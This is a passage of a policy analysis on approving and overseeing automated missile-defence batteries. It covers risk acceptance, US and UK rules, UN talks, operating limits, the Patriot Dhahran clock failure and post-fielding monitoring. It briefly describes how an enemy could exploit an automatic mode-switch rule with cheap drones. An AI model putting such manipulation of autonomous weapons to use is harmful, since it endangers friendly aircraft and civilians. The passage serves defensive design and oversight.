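The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, which can make them careless about the last column of the table. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, not long after its safety case was completed. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and had not made this clear to its customer. Each open doubt in the battery's case should therefore have a named owner and a deadline.

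### Who accepts the remaining risk

MIL-STD-882E requires an official to accept a known risk before the programme exposes anyone to it. The programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, the executive above the programme manager can accept a serious one, and only the service's most senior acquisition official can accept a high one. A representative of the future users must also agree to any serious or high risk.

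The example battery would probably need approval at the highest level, because the programme can't usefully complete the code analysis for a neural network, and recording that task as incomplete makes the software's contribution to risk high. A manager who wanted to keep the decision at a lower level could claim that reading the short loop of code that does the network's multiplications completes the task, but an assessor should reject that claim.

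Whoever signs the approval should see the risk described in concrete terms. "High residual risk" is easy to sign without discussion, but "up to three friendly aircraft a year if the crew leaves it in automatic mode" will probably lead people to discuss when the crew may use that mode.

### The American rules: senior review and an exemption

The US rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, whose latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", and neither did the 2012 version, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous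 Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted.

Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, it needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the same approvals, so a supplier can't avoid the review by promising to leave autonomous mode switched off.

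Missile defence largely escapes this review. The directive exempts weapons that meet all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises the weapon.
- It selects and engages materiel, meaning equipment such as missiles and not people.
- It provides local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, those with too many threats at once to handle one by one.
- It protects an installation with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

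The exemption includes networked defence, so the weapon does not have to be next to what it protects. The example battery qualifies, but it still has to go through realistic testing, system safety work under MIL-STD-882E and the ordinary approvals for buying weapons. The department's acquisition rules are also supposed to require programmes to record, before development and again before fielding, why the exemption applies.

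The directive's text may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. No update appears to have been made public by late November 2026, though the department could have issued one without announcing it. An assessor should check which version applies before relying on the exemption.

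### Whether the exemption is justified

Supporters can point out that the people at the base have no other protection when missiles arrive faster than anyone can approve shots. The intended targets are missiles, which civilians are unlikely to resemble, and navies have used guns like Phalanx in this role for decades. Senior review might also delay urgent corrections. If the example battery needed it, any substantial change to its algorithms could require two more rounds of approval.

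The main objection to the exemption is that it depends on what the weapon is intended to hit. Patriot killed three people in 2003 when it shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18, neither of which was an intended target. The exemption also relies on an operator's supervision in the attacks that are hardest to supervise. When eight fast missiles arrive together, the example battery's operator has less than a second for each.

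Others criticise the directive as a whole. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the department how it would stop adversaries from manipulating such weapons into causing friendly fire, and what protects civilians in countries that host American forces (Gallego, 2026). Both questions apply equally to defensive weapons.

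Networking weapons together makes it harder to tell which systems the exemption covers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still read the directive as if it covered only the munition, although the software that commands many munitions may be what selects the target. It recommends including that software in the definition. This would matter for Golden Dome. A Patriot battery beside an airfield is local defence, but it is hard to describe an orbiting interceptor that way when it hits a missile over Asia to protect an American city. The software that commands both may be even harder to classify.

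Exempt weapons are still tested, but they don't need senior officials' signatures. The exemption therefore removes an occasion for those officials to decide how many wrongful shots they would accept to stop a missile. A reasonable compromise would keep the exemption for guns and short-range interceptors that can reach only a small, controlled area, and require senior review for any system whose interceptors can reach airspace that airliners use. Under that rule, the example battery would need senior review.

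### The British rules and the legal review

The UK Ministry of Defence's policy, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires confidence in a system to match the reliance that people place on it, but has no scale for how dependable a system must be. The people who own the risk must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence is adequate. If a project can't meet a requirement, it may tailor the policy, but it must assess and manage the extra risk. For any AI component with a major risk or worse, the project should record why it chose AI over existing technology.

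The American directive classifies a weapon by what it can do, while the British policy, JSP 936, looks at whether it contains AI. An old battery that fires automatically by written rules counts as autonomous in the United States, but JSP 936 might not apply to it, because the policy distinguishes systems that only perform pre-programmed actions from autonomous ones. JSP 936 does cover a neural network that only advises an operator, though the American directive requires no senior review for it. The UK Ministry of Defence says projects should identify the operator's alternative sources of information, to show how much influence the advice has. A crew with six seconds and one screen may have no alternative source.

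Both countries also review whether new weapons are lawful. Article 36 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol, and the United States, which is not, requires legal reviews under its own policy. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's general counsel coordinates the legal reviews of weapons that go to senior review. The UK's JSP 936 requires legal advice at the start of a project and at relevant stages afterwards.

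An incoming missile is a lawful target. The harder legal questions are about debris that falls on civilians and aircraft that the battery mistakes for missiles. The law of armed conflict requires both attackers and defenders to distinguish military targets from civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Lawyers therefore need the false-call rate for each condition, not just an overall accuracy figure. They should also know whether closing the airspace is feasible, since that would be a precaution.

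### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. States gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but they did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a rule.

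A missile defence in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under the definition common in this debate, even if its purpose is defensive. The main treaty proposals would still treat it more leniently than some other autonomous weapons, because they sort weapons by target and predictability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots takes a similar position, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), although it would ban any weapon that people cannot meaningfully control.

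A battery that fires at missiles would probably be restricted rather than banned. But a critic could argue that a neural network makes it unpredictable, or that six seconds is too short for meaningful control. Reports of the November outcome mention no separate rule for missile defence, so these questions remain open. The existing law of armed conflict applies in the meantime.

### Conditions of use

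The restrictions that the ICRC proposed in 2021 include limits on targets, on the area and duration of use, and on the situations in which a weapon operates. Directive 3000.09 has a similar requirement. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask an operator for more input. For the example battery in automatic mode, the conditions might be:

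| Condition | Limit for the example battery | What the limit costs |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | Only the low approach that the base has closed to friendly aircraft | Missiles from other directions need an operator's consent |
| Targets | Tracks faster than 150 metres per second that look familiar to the software | Slow drones and new types of missile need consent |
| Time | Two hours, after which a commander must renew it | The renewal may fall due in the middle of an attack |
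| Equipment | Radar, IFF and the link to the airfield all working | One failure during an attack takes away automatic mode |

The time limit reduces the risk considerably. The base sees about 33 friendly tracks in two hours. At 20 false calls per million, the chance of a wrongful shot in that time is about 1 in 1,500, even without the limit on the zone. But that rate comes from peacetime traffic. The simulated attack exercise would support only the looser limit of 1,000 per million, which gives a chance of about 1 in 30. A commander deciding whether to switch modes should use the 1 in 30 figure until better evidence exists.

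Somebody must have the authority to make the switch. The crew can do it fastest, but they may have only their own radar data. A regional headquarters sees more of the sky but may be out of contact. For the example battery, the base's air-defence commander is a sensible choice, with a named deputy for each shift. The crew could make the switch on their own authority only if they had lost contact and received a missile warning from a source other than their own radar.

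Every screen in the chain of command should show the system's current mode. This might have prevented a Patriot from firing at the F/A-18 in 2003.

Going back to a more restricted mode should be easier, but it isn't always safe. During an attack by fast missiles, returning to semi-automatic mode can have the same effect as holding fire. Any operator should therefore be able to block shots at one track or in one zone immediately, while the commander decides on the mode for the whole battery. The system should give a warning well before the two-hour limit expires.

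### Who decides that the threat has grown

General Guetlein said in September 2026 that the plan for Golden Dome is to keep people fully in the loop in peacetime and to automate more as the threat accelerates. In the remarks that Gopalaswamy and Dant quote, he doesn't say who would decide that the threat had accelerated, or who would reverse the increase in automation.

For interceptors in orbit, choosing the automatic mode may be the only decision people get to make. The American Physical Society's calculations show no time to decide after a North Korean launch, so someone would have to choose the mode beforehand, based on intelligence or political warning. The system might then stay in that mode for days. The decision belongs with the president or a senior commander with delegated authority, not with whoever is on watch.

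Software could switch the system to automatic mode faster, but it might respond to the same false data that causes a wrongful shot. Suppose the example battery switched whenever its radar showed four hostile tracks within a minute. A radar fault that created four false tracks would also remove the person who might have questioned them. An enemy who learned the rule could trigger the switch with cheap drones while friendly aircraft were landing. An automatic trigger should at least depend on a separate source, such as a satellite that detects missile launches.

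The number of missiles is also an inadequate measure by itself, because the reliability of a hostile label depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the air. The commander therefore needs to know both numbers, and may be able to clear friendly aircraft from a zone before switching.

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which it has not released, also leaves questions about automation open. According to NDTV, the doctrine warns that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

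Policy alone can change how a weapon operates. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, which reportedly can carry out a whole mission by itself but is run so that an operator must approve each attack. A commander could lift such a restriction with a memo, without changing the software. An approval should therefore name the permitted modes, and any new mode should need a new approval.

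### What ends an approval

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that passed senior review must be reviewed again if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. A battery exempt from senior review has no senior approval that such changes could invalidate. The services must still monitor it for changes that require more testing, but the battery's own approval should list those changes.

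| Change | How it undermines the evidence | What to do before using automatic mode again |
|---|---|---|
| New software, including a retrained network | The test results describe the old version | Repeat the recorded tests, then the hardware tests and some live shots |
| A new threat | It may fly faster or turn harder than the tested missiles | Compare it with the tested limits and extend the tests if it exceeds them |
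| A new neighbouring system | Tracks or commands may arrive from equipment nobody tested with the battery | Repeat the hazard analysis and test the connection |
| A failed or intermittent sensor | The software's inputs no longer match those in the tests | Repair it, and confirm that it stays fixed |
| A longer running time | Small errors may accumulate beyond what the tests covered | Restart within the tested limit, or test for longer |

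The case in the third row will come up often in Golden Dome. According to Defense Daily, Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the task force preparing for it, said his staff's integration work would let the defence use "any sensor, best shooter". Each new sensor then becomes a neighbour of every launcher. Ten sensors and ten launchers make 100 pairs, and an eleventh sensor adds ten more. Testing every pair with every software version will soon be impractical, so the programme will need strict rules for what a track message must contain, including its age and the health of the radar that produced it.

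A supplier can also change the software. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system their forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. New Pentagon software rules, in force since 8 September 2026, require a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to produce or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Those records would help an assessor check whether a battery in the field has changed since it passed its assessment.

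### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have stopped it never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a GAO report, traced the failure to a timing error that grew for as long as the battery ran.

After Patriot's radar detects an object, the software predicts where the object should be next and searches a small region there, called the range gate. The prediction depends on accurate time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer kept 24 bits and cut off the rest, which made each tenth of a second too short by about 0.000000095 seconds.

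The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

| Hours since restart | Clock error | Shift in the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.07 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.34 seconds | 687 metres |

GAO calculated that after about 20 hours the shift was large enough for the radar to miss a Scud. At Dhahran the software searched in the wrong place, found nothing and treated the first detection as false.

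When the software subtracted one time reading from another, an error shared by both would mostly cancel. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the mathematician Robert Skeel explained that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to help Patriot deal with fast missiles, but had not used it everywhere in the code. The software was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from a more accurate one, and an old error that had mostly cancelled before the change became dangerous.

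On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation. Officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

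A restart would have taken about a minute and reset the clock. Patriot's designers had expected it to fight aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours, so nobody had shown that it would work after four days in one place. An approval that limited the running time to what the Army had tested would have required restarts, even if nobody had found the error in the clock.

Dhahran also supports the case for faster approvals, since the corrected software took ten days to reach the battery. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials who approve counter-drone systems to treat delay as a risk. They are to grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests suggest low or manageable risk, and to finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. A rejected request needs a signed explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's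 Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Time-limited approvals are a good idea, and one would have suited the Patriot correction. But this kind of approval process risks making it harder to refuse a system than to approve it. The services also may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change creates a new risk", according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the department's announcement. That rule avoids needless work if officials count changes in the weapon's surroundings as well as changes to the weapon. A counter-drone gun moved from a desert outpost to the example base would have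 the same parts and purpose, but hundreds of friendly aircraft would now fly past it every day.

### Monitoring the battery in service

Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring after fielding, but it may not always happen. For an October 2026 report, GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The office that helps projects follow the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, out of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but an assessor should still ask for the name of the person who will do the monitoring.

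The example battery should record:

- every track's label, score and inputs, and what the object turned out to be
- the times of detection, classification, consent and launch
- the software version and the hours since the last restart
- the condition of the radar, IFF and each data link
- every change of mode, with who ordered it and why
- every time the crew overruled the software or tried to.

Staff should compare the labels with the airfield's flight records every day, while people still remember unusual flights. At the approved limit of 20 false calls per million, 12,000 friendly tracks a month would produce an average of 0.24 false calls. One false call in a month is unremarkable, since it would happen about one month in five. Two or more would happen in only about one month in 40, so two should start an investigation and suspend automatic mode until the investigation ends. A battery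 exactly at the limit would still have about a one-in-four chance of triggering an investigation at least once a year, which is acceptable in exchange for catching a worse battery early.

Many warning signs appear before a wrongful shot:

| Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Fewer friendly aircraft than usual answer IFF | A faulty interrogator or an outdated code |
| The battery and the airfield radar disagree about an aircraft's position | A misaligned radar or a clock error |
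| More friendly tracks score close to the hostile threshold | A change in traffic, weather or radar software |
| The software flags many more tracks as unfamiliar | A new type of aircraft or threat, or a damaged sensor |
| Classification takes longer than the time budget allows | Overloaded software or a slow network |
| Crews stop questioning labels, or start to ignore them | Too much trust, too many false calls or too little time |
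| Crew members give different answers about the current mode | A poor display or a bad handover between shifts |

In quiet periods, any of these should return the battery to semi-automatic mode until someone finds the cause. On USS Gettysburg, crews had worked around failing equipment for weeks, and each fault probably seemed manageable by itself. The approval should therefore also limit how many minor faults the battery may have at once.

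Restricting the battery during an attack is sometimes too dangerous, so the commander needs rules written beforehand that match each failure to a response. If IFF fails, for example, the battery might keep firing automatically in the closed zone and need consent everywhere else. If its track positions disagree with the airfield radar's, automatic firing should stop in every zone, because the battery may be placing tracks in the wrong zone.
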